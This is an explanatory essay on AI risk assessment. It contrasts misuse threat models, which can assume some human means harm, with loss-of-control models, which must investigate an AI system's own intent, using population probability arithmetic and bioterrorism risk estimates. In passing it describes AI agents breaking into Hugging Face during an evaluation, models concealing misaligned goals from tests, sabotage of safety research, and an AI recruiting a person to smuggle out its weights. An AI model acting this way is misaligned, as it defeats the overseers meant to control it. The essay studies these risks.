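# Why AI misuse threat models can assume malicious intent and AI loss-of-control threat models cannot

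## The two kinds of threat actor in AI risk assessment

AI risk assessment means estimating how likely an AI system is to contribute to serious harm, how large that harm would be, and how well the precautions around the system would hold. AI developers, government institutes and outside evaluators do much of this work with threat models, which are explicit accounts of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, with what abilities and against which defences. Many threat models deal with misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example by getting a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. Others deal with loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control and people find it very hard or impossible to regain it.

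In AI misuse, the attacker is a person, and among billions of people someone almost certainly wants to do harm. An assessor can therefore assume malicious intent and study what an AI system would add to a malicious person's abilities. In loss of control, the possible attacker is the AI system itself. Nobody knows in advance whether it intends harm, so the assessor has to investigate its intent as well as its abilities.

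### Capability, intent and opportunity

A threat actor is the person, group or AI system that carries out the harmful steps in a threat model. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use its Claude models for hacking, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse and conventional weapons development, among other things. AI systems have also been threat actors. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their intent is open to dispute in a way that a fraudster's is not. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, allowed that one could call the hack itself intentional harm, but judged that most of what went wrong around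 it was incidental.

Security analysts commonly assess a threat actor's capability, harmful intent and opportunity. Capability is what the actor can do when it tries. Harmful intent is a goal or settled disposition that leads the actor to choose harmful actions, whether as an end or as a means. A gang that locks a hospital's computers for ransom has harmful intent, even if it only wants money. Opportunity is the chance to act, which can come from access, timing or a gap in the defences. A resentful engineer who knows how to shut down a power station has no opportunity to do so without a working login.

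AI affects capability and opportunity differently in the two families of threat model. When the attacker is human, an AI system raises the attacker's capability, and this increase is called uplift. Safeguards, measures that block, detect or limit harmful actions, reduce the attacker's opportunity to get uplift. When the AI system is the possible attacker, the capability is its own, and its opportunity depends on the permissions people have given it and how closely they monitor its use of them.

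The habit of combining capability with intent is older than AI safety. Defence analysts have long worked with the adage that threat equals capability times intent, and Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced it to what appears to be its source. That is a 1958 article by J. David Singer in *The Journal of Conflict Resolution*, "Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma", where the formula stands on page 94:

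Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Threat is the product of capability and intent, so it is zero if either is zero. A heavily armed friend is no threat, and neither is an unarmed enemy. Singer, writing about Cold War disarmament, concluded that states should give the United Nations custody of their weapons rather than dismantle them, which would have reduced the states' capability. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended instead because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

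Greenhough calls the equation a quasi-formula, which seems right. The terms have no units, opportunity has no term of its own, and both terms are estimates, so the product describes how threatened somebody feels and may be wrong about the danger. The equation is useful for showing what an assessor needs to know, and it fits loss of control better than misuse. Singer's adversary was a single government whose weapons an observer could try to count and whose intentions the observer had to guess. An assessor of loss of control is in much the same position, with one identifiable model whose abilities can be tested and whose goals are hard to determine. An assessor of misuse has no particular adversary, so the intent term becomes a question of whether at least one person who might get hold of the system means harm.

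### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) also sorts severe AI risks by structural features such as "which actor, if any, has bad intent". It groups risks this way rather than by subject, such as cyberattacks, because risks with the same kind of adversary call for similar defences.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" defines misuse as a user deliberately directing an AI system to do something harmful that its developer did not want it to do, such as helping a hacker attack critical infrastructure. It defines misalignment as the AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, for example by giving confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny but that the system knows are wrong. The paper's summary diagram gives the key driver of risk as "The user is an adversary"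 for misuse and "The AI is an adversary" for misalignment.

The scheme's other two areas, mistakes and structural risks, do not involve an adversary. In a mistake, the AI system does not know that its outputs will cause harm, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line that it does not know needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues left both areas outside the scope of their paper.

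Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" more broadly than a court would. They include a model that has learned an "instinctive" bias, and a model that training has led to sincerely believe that some harmful action is good. Their AI adversary may therefore have no malice in the ordinary sense, and what counts as harmful intent in an AI system is a separate question. They also warn that misuse and misalignment overlap. For example, a misaligned AI system might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

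Misalignment, in the broad sense needed to compare many sources, is an AI system's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. Loss of control is a situation that this tendency might produce. A misaligned system can be too weak or too well guarded to escape control. Control can also fail because people give it up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the possibility that humans deliberately release highly agentic AI systems.

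Sources disagree about how severe a situation must be to count as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and observes that on a loose reading even a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails would count. The stricter definition is more useful for comparing loss of control with catastrophic misuse because it keeps the stakes on the two sides roughly equal.

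The choice of adversary shapes the questions assessors ask. For misuse, Shah and colleagues ask what capabilities the AI system has, what a threat actor would do with them, and what kinds of threat actor might be involved. Their list does not include whether any such actor exists. They typically test for dangerous capabilities in the hope of showing that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the capability to help. This is called an inability argument, and it applies whatever anyone's intent.

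For loss of control, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* considers both capabilities and propensities, meaning how often and why AI systems use the capabilities that could undermine control. A propensity is a pattern of behaviour that an assessor can at least try to measure, and harmful intent is one possible explanation for it. The key evidence gaps listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include uncertainty about how capabilities and propensities will develop and a lack of detailed threat modelling.

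### Two threat models in one document

Anthropic applies both approaches to the same models in its published assessments. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in a report for Anthropic on misalignment risk, wrote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling catastrophic risks, had so far come into force mainly to address high-stakes human misuse. Commitments about risks arising from the model's own behaviour were to follow. By February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered both kinds of risk, with one section on known chemical and biological weapons and another on sabotage by AI models. It concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic rated both risks "very low but not negligible", but used different reasoning for each.

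The weapons section begins with individuals or groups with fairly modest resources who, Anthropic writes, "sometimes attempt mass murder", for motives that are sometimes known and sometimes unknown. The motives can stay unknown because the rest of the argument doesn't depend on them. Anthropic does specify the attackers' means. They are few, have limited money and may have an undergraduate degree in a science. In the sabotage section, the actor is an AI model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. This section addresses motive immediately. The model might pursue dangerous goals strategically and persistently, pursue them now and then in some situations, or make an innocent mistake where the stakes are high.

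Anthropic notes that terrorists have used chemical and biological agents before, though rarely and with limited casualties, and that preliminary analysis suggests AI could make such events materially more likely. It gives biological threats priority because the consequences could be so severe, "even if the overall rate of attempts is relatively small". This reasoning assumes that the rate of attempts is low but above zero.

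The company describes conditions that would make sabotage more or less likely, instead of citing a record. Sabotage would be very unlikely if AI models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and humans were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It would be "highly plausible" if models did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior staff do. Its likelihood would then also depend on how closely people monitored the models and on "the extent to which AIs had dangerous goals", a condition that has no counterpart in the weapons section.

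The evidence differs for the two kinds of threat actor. For weapons, most of it concerns uplift, meaning how much a model helps someone who wants to cause harm. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used the internet and the other used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and the internet group scored 25% while the Claude group scored 63%. The Claude group's score was 2.53 times as high, slightly below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as the threshold for its stronger protections. Every participant still ran into critical failures.

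Anthropic concedes that such results are hard to translate into help for a real attacker over months of work. One reason it gives is uncertainty about threat actors' characteristics and skill, but it never questions whether they exist. It argues that its weaker models contribute little catastrophic risk because they could give threat actors little uplift, "even if fully accessible to them". For its stronger models, it relies on safeguards and considers how a determined attacker might get past them, such as by finding or buying a jailbreak (a technique for defeating a model's refusals) or stealing the model's weights.

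The evidence in the sabotage section is mostly about the model's goals. Anthropic's main concern is "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that would consistently push the model towards potentially catastrophic sabotage across a wide range of ordinary uses. Anthropic argues that its current training is relatively unlikely to produce such goals, that its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found no sign of them, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. These three claims take up about fourteen pages, while the motives of human attackers take up little more than a sentence. A fourth claim, that the model has limited ability to reason in hidden ways and carry out complex plans, supports the argument that safeguards would catch any sabotage it still attempted.

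Under the third claim, a model's skill at deception would make it more dangerous and, unlike capability in the weapons section, would also make the evidence about its goals less trustworthy. This is one reason for Anthropic's caution. The company rules out coherent dangerous goals with "high but not perfect confidence". It considers its case weaker against context-dependent misalignment (harmful behaviour that appears only in some situations) and assumes that rare forms of it may exist undiscovered.

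The company's next report, in August 2026, made the difference more explicit. According to thezvi, Anthropic now divides misalignment risk into types and factors each type into the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that goes unmitigated. The probability of occurrence serves roughly the same purpose as estimated intent did for Singer. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the chemical and biological threat model as less formalised. thezvi accepts the factoring as an "accounting identity", true by definition, but is less sure that anyone can measure the factors. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

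### The two claims

Leaving aside accidents, the contrast comes down to the first factor in two products:

Misuse: P(harm) = P(at least one person intends it) × P(somebody succeeds, given that intent)

Loss of control: P(harm) = P(the AI system has harmful intent) × P(it succeeds, given that intent)

The first claim is that the intent factor in misuse is close to 1, because so many people could use the AI system that at least one of them almost certainly wants the harm. An assessor could then drop this factor and focus entirely on the other one, which contains capability, uplift and safeguards. Nearly every user could still be harmless, and anyone who wants the harm may lack the patience, money or laboratory skill to cause it. The claim would fail for a harm that practically nobody wants, or one that only a handful of people could attempt.

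The second claim is that no similar argument fixes the intent factor for an AI system. This claim concerns what assessors know and does not imply that the factor is small. Without evidence, setting it to 0 would be as unjustified as setting it to 1. Assessors may still choose 1 as a precaution. Shah and colleagues do something like this in their second line of defence, which borrows from computer security and treats the AI system as an untrusted insider. That choice guides the design of safeguards but does not change the actual probability of harmful intent. The second claim would fail if training and testing could establish a model's goals, or if running millions of copies of a model made at least one hostile copy as close to certain as at least one hostile person among millions of people.

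## Why a large human population almost certainly contains someone with harmful intent

The reason for setting the intent factor in misuse close to 1 is a short calculation. Take one particular harm, such as releasing a lethal pathogen, and let p be the chance that a randomly chosen user of an AI system wants to cause it. The chance that this user does not want to is 1 − p. If users form their intentions independently, the chance that none of N users wants the harm is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that somebody does:

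P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of N users independently has a given harmful intention with probability p, the expected number who have it is Np. The chance that none of them has it is (1 − p)^N, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−Np), so it depends almost entirely on the product Np. An intention a thousand times rarer is therefore about as likely to appear in a population a thousand times larger.

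Suppose that an AI system has a billion users and that 1 in 10 million of them wants the harm. The expected number is 100. The chance that there is nobody at all is about e^(−100), which has 43 zeros after the decimal point. An assessor can treat the existence of a malicious user as certain, even though 99.99999% of users are harmless. Other values give very different answers:

| Users | Share who want the harm | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
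|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 100 | practically 100% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 (vetted) | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |

If the expected number of people who want the harm is one, there is still a 37% chance that nobody does. The chance of at least one malicious user passes 95% only when the expected number reaches about three. Among 10,000 vetted users, a malicious user is no longer almost certain, even if the intention is as common as it is among a billion users.

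Whether it is safe to assume that someone wants to cause harm therefore depends on the particular harm and the particular set of people. The assumption is safe for fraud on a system open to the public, but less safe for killing everyone on Earth, since even most mass murderers want some people to survive. None of the values of p in the table was measured.

### What the calculation takes for granted

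N must include everyone who can use the system, with or without the developer's approval. Publishing a model's weights extends N to everyone with suitable hardware, and anyone who steals the weights also counts. People who want to cause harm may also try harder than others to get access. If 1 in 10,000 of the vetted users had applied in order to misuse the system, the chance of at least one malicious user among them would be 63% instead of 0.1%. The lower figure holds only if malicious people are no more common among approved users than among the public.

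Intentions are not fully independent either, because people recruit, inspire and copy one another. Suppose the billion users were divided into a million groups of 1,000, and everyone in a group had the same intention. With p still at 1 in 10 million, the expected number of malicious users would still be 100, but they would come in blocks of 1,000, so the chance that there are any at all would drop to about 10%. Human society is nowhere near this uniform. Most people who would like to commit an atrocity have never met one another, and their grievances, beliefs and illnesses have separate causes. A billion people therefore still amount to a very large number of independent chances, while copies of a single AI model may not.

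The formula also wrongly gives everybody the same p, which makes it understate the chance of a malicious user. In a population of a billion where everyone has a 1 in a billion chance of wanting the harm, the chance that at least one person wants it is 63%. If one person were certain to want it and everyone else were certain not to, the average would be the same, but the chance would be 100%.

An assessor's uncertainty about p, by contrast, lowers the chance of at least one malicious user. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that each person has a 2 in a billion chance of wanting the harm, and a 50% chance that nobody would ever want it. The average is again 1 in a billion, but the chance of at least one malicious user among a billion is only 43%. Adding more users could never raise it above 50%, because a larger population makes no difference if nobody would ever want the harm,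 so the assessor still needs evidence that p is above zero.

### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to technologies that could devastate civilisation. He imagines a history in which anybody could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. One person would still find it very hard to build enough bombs to destroy civilisation and get them to hundreds of cities, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. Their motives would include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusions and curiosity about what would happen.

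Bostrom calls the people at the far end of the range of human motives the "apocalyptic residual". They would act in ways that destroy civilisation "even at high cost to themselves", so the threat of punishment would not stop them. He writes that his conclusion about the bombs "almost follows" from the law of large numbers and the assumption that any randomly selected person has a small but appreciable chance of being motivated to cause such destruction.

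The argument depends mostly on that assumption. The law of large numbers implies that the share of malicious people in a large population will be close to p, but it does not determine p. Bostrom defends the assumption by arguing that human character and circumstances vary so much that, however immoral or self-defeating an action is, some fraction of people would choose it. He suggests, as a plausible figure rather than a measurement, that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people today.

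Bostrom argues that the danger depends on how many people in the residual also have the means of destruction. He notes that a handful of actors capable of a nuclear first strike would not be very alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to launch one. Similarly, if only specialists in certain laboratories could at first use a dangerous biotechnology, screening job applicants more closely could noticeably reduce the risk for a few years, until the technique became easy enough for others.

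Reducing the residual in the whole population is much less effective. Milan Ćirković, of the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, has proposed doing this through deradicalisation. If 100 people wanted to cause a harm and each could do so alone, deradicalising 50 would still leave 50, so it would be just as certain that a malicious person existed. If the expected number of such people was one, halving it would usefully reduce the chance that at least one existed from 63% to 39%.

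Bostrom estimates that halving the number of malicious people might cut the risk from easily used destructive technologies by 5% or 10%. He assumes that estimates of how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with some future technology are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Halving their number is a change of only 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 5% to 10% of a range spanning three to six orders of magnitude.

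### A model with time in it

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, asked how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members are able to end it. In his model, E is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is:

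C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

This is the same formula as the one for the chance that nobody in a population wants the harm, with E × y person-years in place of N people. Half of all such civilisations would end within about 0.7/(EP) years.

Sotos estimates that E is now about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia with their nuclear arsenals, and argues that biotechnology could raise it enormously. To estimate how many people might be able to exploit some future genetic technique, he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. The papers listed about 1.56 million author names, of which almost 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. If only 10,000 people had the means to end civilisation, and each had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of doing so, the risk would be 0.1% per year and about 1% over ten years, the same as for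 the 10,000 vetted users. With a million people, P would have to be below 1 in a billion to keep the risk that low, which Sotos calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

The arithmetic is sound, but it relies on uncertain inputs. Sotos says that far fewer people engineer organisms than publish on genetic techniques, and he picks values of P without measuring them. His P covers accidents and ineptitude as well as harmful intent, and his model assumes the technology never fails. The exponent also treats each person's risk as independent from year to year, although a microbiologist who was harmless last year is probably harmless this year too. Unless new people keep gaining the means, risk from intent would build up more slowly than the model implies. Sotos would count machine intelligences in E if they had such means, but the formula would then require them to act independently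 of one another.

### Evidence that people want to cause mass harm

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of a group that wanted to kill a very large number of people. It began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help avert, but later decided the cult should hasten it. After a humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, he ordered the cult to obtain botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison.

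Members brewed enormous quantities of a yellow liquid that they hoped contained the toxin. They sprayed it from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, apparently without harming anybody. In 1993 they tried anthrax, probably a vaccine strain, and again seem to have harmed no one. The cult did kill and injure people with sarin, a nerve agent, in several attacks, including the one on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

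Much of what is known about the biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, so the evidence of intent is unusually direct. Aum had the intent and the money for years but still lacked the ability to carry out a biological attack. In the population formula, however, Aum should count as close to a single case, because about a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes under one leader, and ordinary members often helped without knowing what they were part of.

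Aum is one of many cases. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* counts 565 events between 1990 and 2020, of which 434 involved chemical agents and 123 biological ones. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a list of 24 crimes with biological agents between 1990 and 2015 and a further 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014. *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel* recounts how attackers in Oregon contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants with salmonella in 1984, making 751 people ill.

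Such records show that some people want to hurt others with these weapons, but they are weaker evidence that many want to kill thousands. The bioterrorism figures include hoaxes and threats, and 26 of the 565 events involved butyric acid, which is known mainly for its foul smell. The counts also cannot be converted directly into a value of p, because people who want to cause harm but never try leave no record.

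Evidence from cybercrime is more plentiful, and some of it already involves AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that by November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers were using AI agents with software originally designed for authorised security testing. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one such tool, Artex. So we don't need a probability argument to establish that some AI users want to steal data or extort money. But most of these attackers presumably want money or secrets, so their number is little evidence of how many people want to cause a pandemic.

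According to the NCSC, the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. This fits the agency's broader judgement in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals. If that is right, an assessor can treat intent as roughly fixed and study what AI adds to attackers' ability.

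The two are partly related. Shah and colleagues point out that greater destructive power increases the incentive to attack, and Bostrom expects that one successful attack would give other people the idea. Both effects would raise p and so strengthen the assumption that somebody has harmful intent.

### How misuse becomes a question about capability

In Shah and colleagues' procedure for testing whether a malicious person could succeed with an AI system's help, the assessor first describes types of possible attackers and their motivations, as cybersecurity analysts do. Motivation affects what an attacker would attempt, but the assessor doesn't have to establish whether any particular person fits the description. One of the paper's examples is an amateur who wants to build a biological weapon. A government weapons programme would need a separate analysis because it can employ specialists and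 has less use for basic instruction.

The assessor then works out how this actor could use the AI system to cause the harm, and at which steps the actor would fail without help. Aum faced several such steps. According to Bleek, the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium. If it had, it would probably have struggled to grow the bacteria, its members would almost certainly have been exposed to them, and its crude equipment would have sickened few outsiders. An AI system that could only explain how to grow bacteria would not have gotten the cult past the other steps.

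Once the obstacles are identified, the assessor can set a capability threshold. Shah and colleagues define this as the point where an actor with the model would be considerably better able to cause severe harm than one with existing tools alone. A model that repeats what a search engine already provides gives little uplift by this measure. Setting the threshold before testing also commits the developer to a decision once the results arrive. But thresholds can be vague. If the threshold is whether a model might "meaningfully" help an amateur build a weapon, somebody has to decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons count.

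Testing whether an amateur can build a biological weapon would be unethical, so evaluators measure performance on proxy tasks. They may give the model multiple-choice questions, have experts mark its longer answers, or let it attempt practical tasks as an agent. In a human uplift trial, people try to complete a difficult task with the model's help. In Anthropic's trial, for example, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. They presumably had no wish to hurt anybody, but the experimenters instructed them to pursue a harmful goal and measured what they could do. Assuming malicious intent lets evaluators study attacks without having to find people who want to carry them out.

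A low score may mean only that the evaluators did not try hard enough. Shah and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test versions of the model whose safeguards do not hide its abilities, and to work about as hard to improve its performance as a motivated attacker would. They mention a case in which researchers raised a model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, for example by giving it software tools and having it reason in steps. How much effort is enough remains an open question, and the answer depends partly on how persistent a real attacker would be.

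If the model falls far enough short of the threshold, the developer can make an inability argument. Developers cannot test continuously, so they leave a safety margin in case the model's abilities grow before the next evaluation. The number of malicious users then matters much less, because the model would give each of them little extra help. Some might still cause harm without AI, as Aum did with sarin.

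If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are sufficient. These may include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, protecting the weights from theft and restricting access to vetted users. Refusals and monitoring make it harder for a malicious user to succeed. Vetting could instead mean that a malicious user is no longer almost certain, because it reduces the number of people with access and, if it works, the share of them who are malicious. If the weights were stolen, a malicious user could become almost certain again.

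Testers known as a red team then try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would. A real attacker might invest far more effort than the testers can, so Shah and colleagues suggest giving the testers advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards. The testers' success or failure shows how difficult it is to reach the dangerous capability. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that relating this difficulty to the overall risk needs more research.

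*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) recommends a similar order of questions. Evaluators ask whether a system could serve a malicious purpose at all, then how well it would do so compared with other methods, and finally whether people use it that way in practice. Only the last stage directly tests what malicious people choose to do, and its observations are incomplete because attackers hide their activity. Goldstein and Sastry stress that the likelihood of misuse depends on attackers' skills, resources and intentions as well as on the model. An assessor who has established that at least one malicious person exists still does not know how many there are, how capable they are or how often they will try.

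## What misuse assessments still need to know about attackers

A simple formula relates the number of malicious people to the number of successful attacks they can be expected to carry out:

Expected successes per year = people with intent × each person's yearly chance of trying × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose that 100 people want to release a lethal pathogen and that each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year. On average, that makes one attempt a year. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, there will be an average of one success every thousand years. If an AI system raises the success rate to 1%, the average rises to one every hundred years.

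Perfect tests of the AI system could show that it makes success ten times as likely, but not that 100 people want to use it this way. With 1,000 such people, the expected rate with AI would be one success a decade. With 10, it would be one in a thousand years, the same as for 100 people without AI. The population formula doesn't help estimate how many such people there are, because it gives a chance above 99.99% that at least one malicious person exists whether the expected number is 10, 100 or 1,000.

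Assessors also need to know whether the people with intent are the people with skill, because an average success rate can mislead. Suppose that one of the 100 is a trained virologist whose attempts would succeed 10% of the time, and that the other 99 would always fail. The average success rate is still 0.1%. If the virologist is as likely to try as anyone else, the expected number of successes is 0.001 a year. The expected number rises to 0.1 if the virologist tries every year and falls to zero if the virologist never tries.

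### Whether intent and skill coincide

Two rare traits seldom occur in the same person unless something connects them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that some 220 million people could afford to try to make a dangerous virus, and that about 89,000 of them, or 1 in 2,500, could currently make one and get past practical obstacles such as the police. If 100 of the 220 million wanted to cause an epidemic, and their intent was unrelated to their skill, the expected number who could do it would be 0.04.

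The skill is scarce partly because written instructions do not convey all of it. Making a virus takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and from mentors. It includes manual laboratory skills and the judgement to work out why an experiment failed. Righetti draws partly on Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of past weapons programmes, for how hard non-experts would find the trial and error involved. On this view, a person with malicious intent would need long training or skilled colleagues, and either could expose the plan. Experts disagree about how large this barrier is, which adds to Anthropic's uncertainty about what its test results mean for real attackers.

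Many would-be attackers also give up too soon to learn much. Using terrorism case studies and a survey, Righetti estimated that of those who put in a month of effort, 32% would continue for three months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. One plausible reason is that they could turn to easier weapons, such as conventional explosives. By these estimates, an AI system that let attackers succeed within three months could help about four times as many of them as one that still required a year's work.

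Intent and skill sometimes coincide. The FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher, of sending the anthrax letters that killed people in the United States in 2001. Specialists are more aware that such an attack is possible and more likely to succeed at it, so Righetti assumes that biologists with a laboratory PhD are ten times as likely to try as people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. But the assumed rate for the biologists is still only 0.3 attempts per million a year.

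AI could give people who already want to cause harm the ability to do so. In Righetti's main AI scenario, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. Among the 100 people who want an epidemic, the expected number who could cause one would then rise from 0.04 to about 0.45, even if nobody became more malicious.

### A risk model of lone attackers

Righetti's calculation covers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. It multiplies six factors: the number of people with a given education and enough money, the share who could make a virus, the share of those who would get past practical obstacles, the yearly rate of trying (putting in at least a month of effort), the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

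The AI scenario assumes that AI systems enable an extra 10 percentage points of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus and can also help them plan an attack. It leaves out any new safeguards. Righetti's central estimates, with the AI scenario after the arrow, are:

| Education | People who could afford to try | Could make a virus | Would then get past practical obstacles | Would try, per million per year |
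|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhD | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Science or engineering bachelor's | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Other | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives about 0.008 capable attempts a year today, or roughly one every 120 years. The AI scenario gives about 0.057, or one every 18 years. Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20%, so the yearly risk of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. Righetti's own simulations, which cover a range of values, give 0.15% and 1.05%. Righetti estimates that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. The simulations give 2,000 expected deaths a year today and 14,000 in the AI scenario, about half the result of multiplying the central figures.

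The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that rarely attempt attacks. Biologists with PhDs make about three quarters of the attempts by capable people today but only about a fifth in the AI scenario, where people with bachelor's degrees make most of them. A precaution aimed at laboratory staff would therefore miss much of the added risk.

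The rate at which people try to cause an epidemic is among the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Righetti counted about two cases in 30 years in which a science graduate might have chosen an epidemic weapon if one had been available, or about 0.01 per million people a year. If attempts to cause an epidemic are as common as publicly known plots by Americans to assassinate their president, the rate is about 0.1. A survey of experts and forecasters gave 1 to 100 per million for biology PhDs, which Righetti treated as an upper bound because some answers seemed unreasonably high. Righetti's final range for this group, 0.03 to 3 per million, still spans a factor of 100.

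Public records may also miss most attempts. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that the true rate was above 10. Rates can change quickly, too. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed Righetti's estimates and gave their own. The median expert expected the AI scenario to raise the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.2% to 0.6%, a smaller increase than Righetti estimated. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. For several inputs, some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

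### Whether easier means create intent

In the AI scenario, Righetti doubles the rate of attempts by people without a biology PhD, reasoning that someone who expects three months of work and a 20% chance of success is more likely to start than someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance. Without the doubling, Righetti's central figures would give a yearly risk of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Over a third of the risk in the AI scenario comes from an assumption about motivation that no test of an AI system's abilities could confirm.

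Because the factors multiply, raising both ability and motivation increases expected deaths much more than raising either alone. Righetti found that raising the laboratory success rate of people with bachelor's degrees to 10% would leave expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only the share of them who try to 1 per million would leave expected deaths below 33,000 a year. Doing both would bring expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

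Making a type of attack easier could lead more people to attempt it without making anyone more violent. Someone who already wants to kill many people might choose a virus over a bomb once a virus seemed achievable. This is consistent with the NCSC's judgement that AI is unlikely to change attackers' fundamental goals, since only the weapon changes. Goldstein and Sastry likewise expect attackers to be more likely to use an AI system the more useful it is to them.

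The historical evidence is mixed. COVID-19 showed what a pandemic could do, yet it does not seem to have made Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons. Both had directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, such as chemical agents and anthrax, and an epidemic might well have killed their own supporters. Lone attackers may behave differently because they have fewer allies to worry about. Precedent is also an unreliable guide, since al-Qaeda carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 despite its initial scepticism about the plan's scale and complexity.

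### Attackers who want money

Attacks are far more common in cybercrime, so the numbers ought to be easier to estimate. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built risk models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

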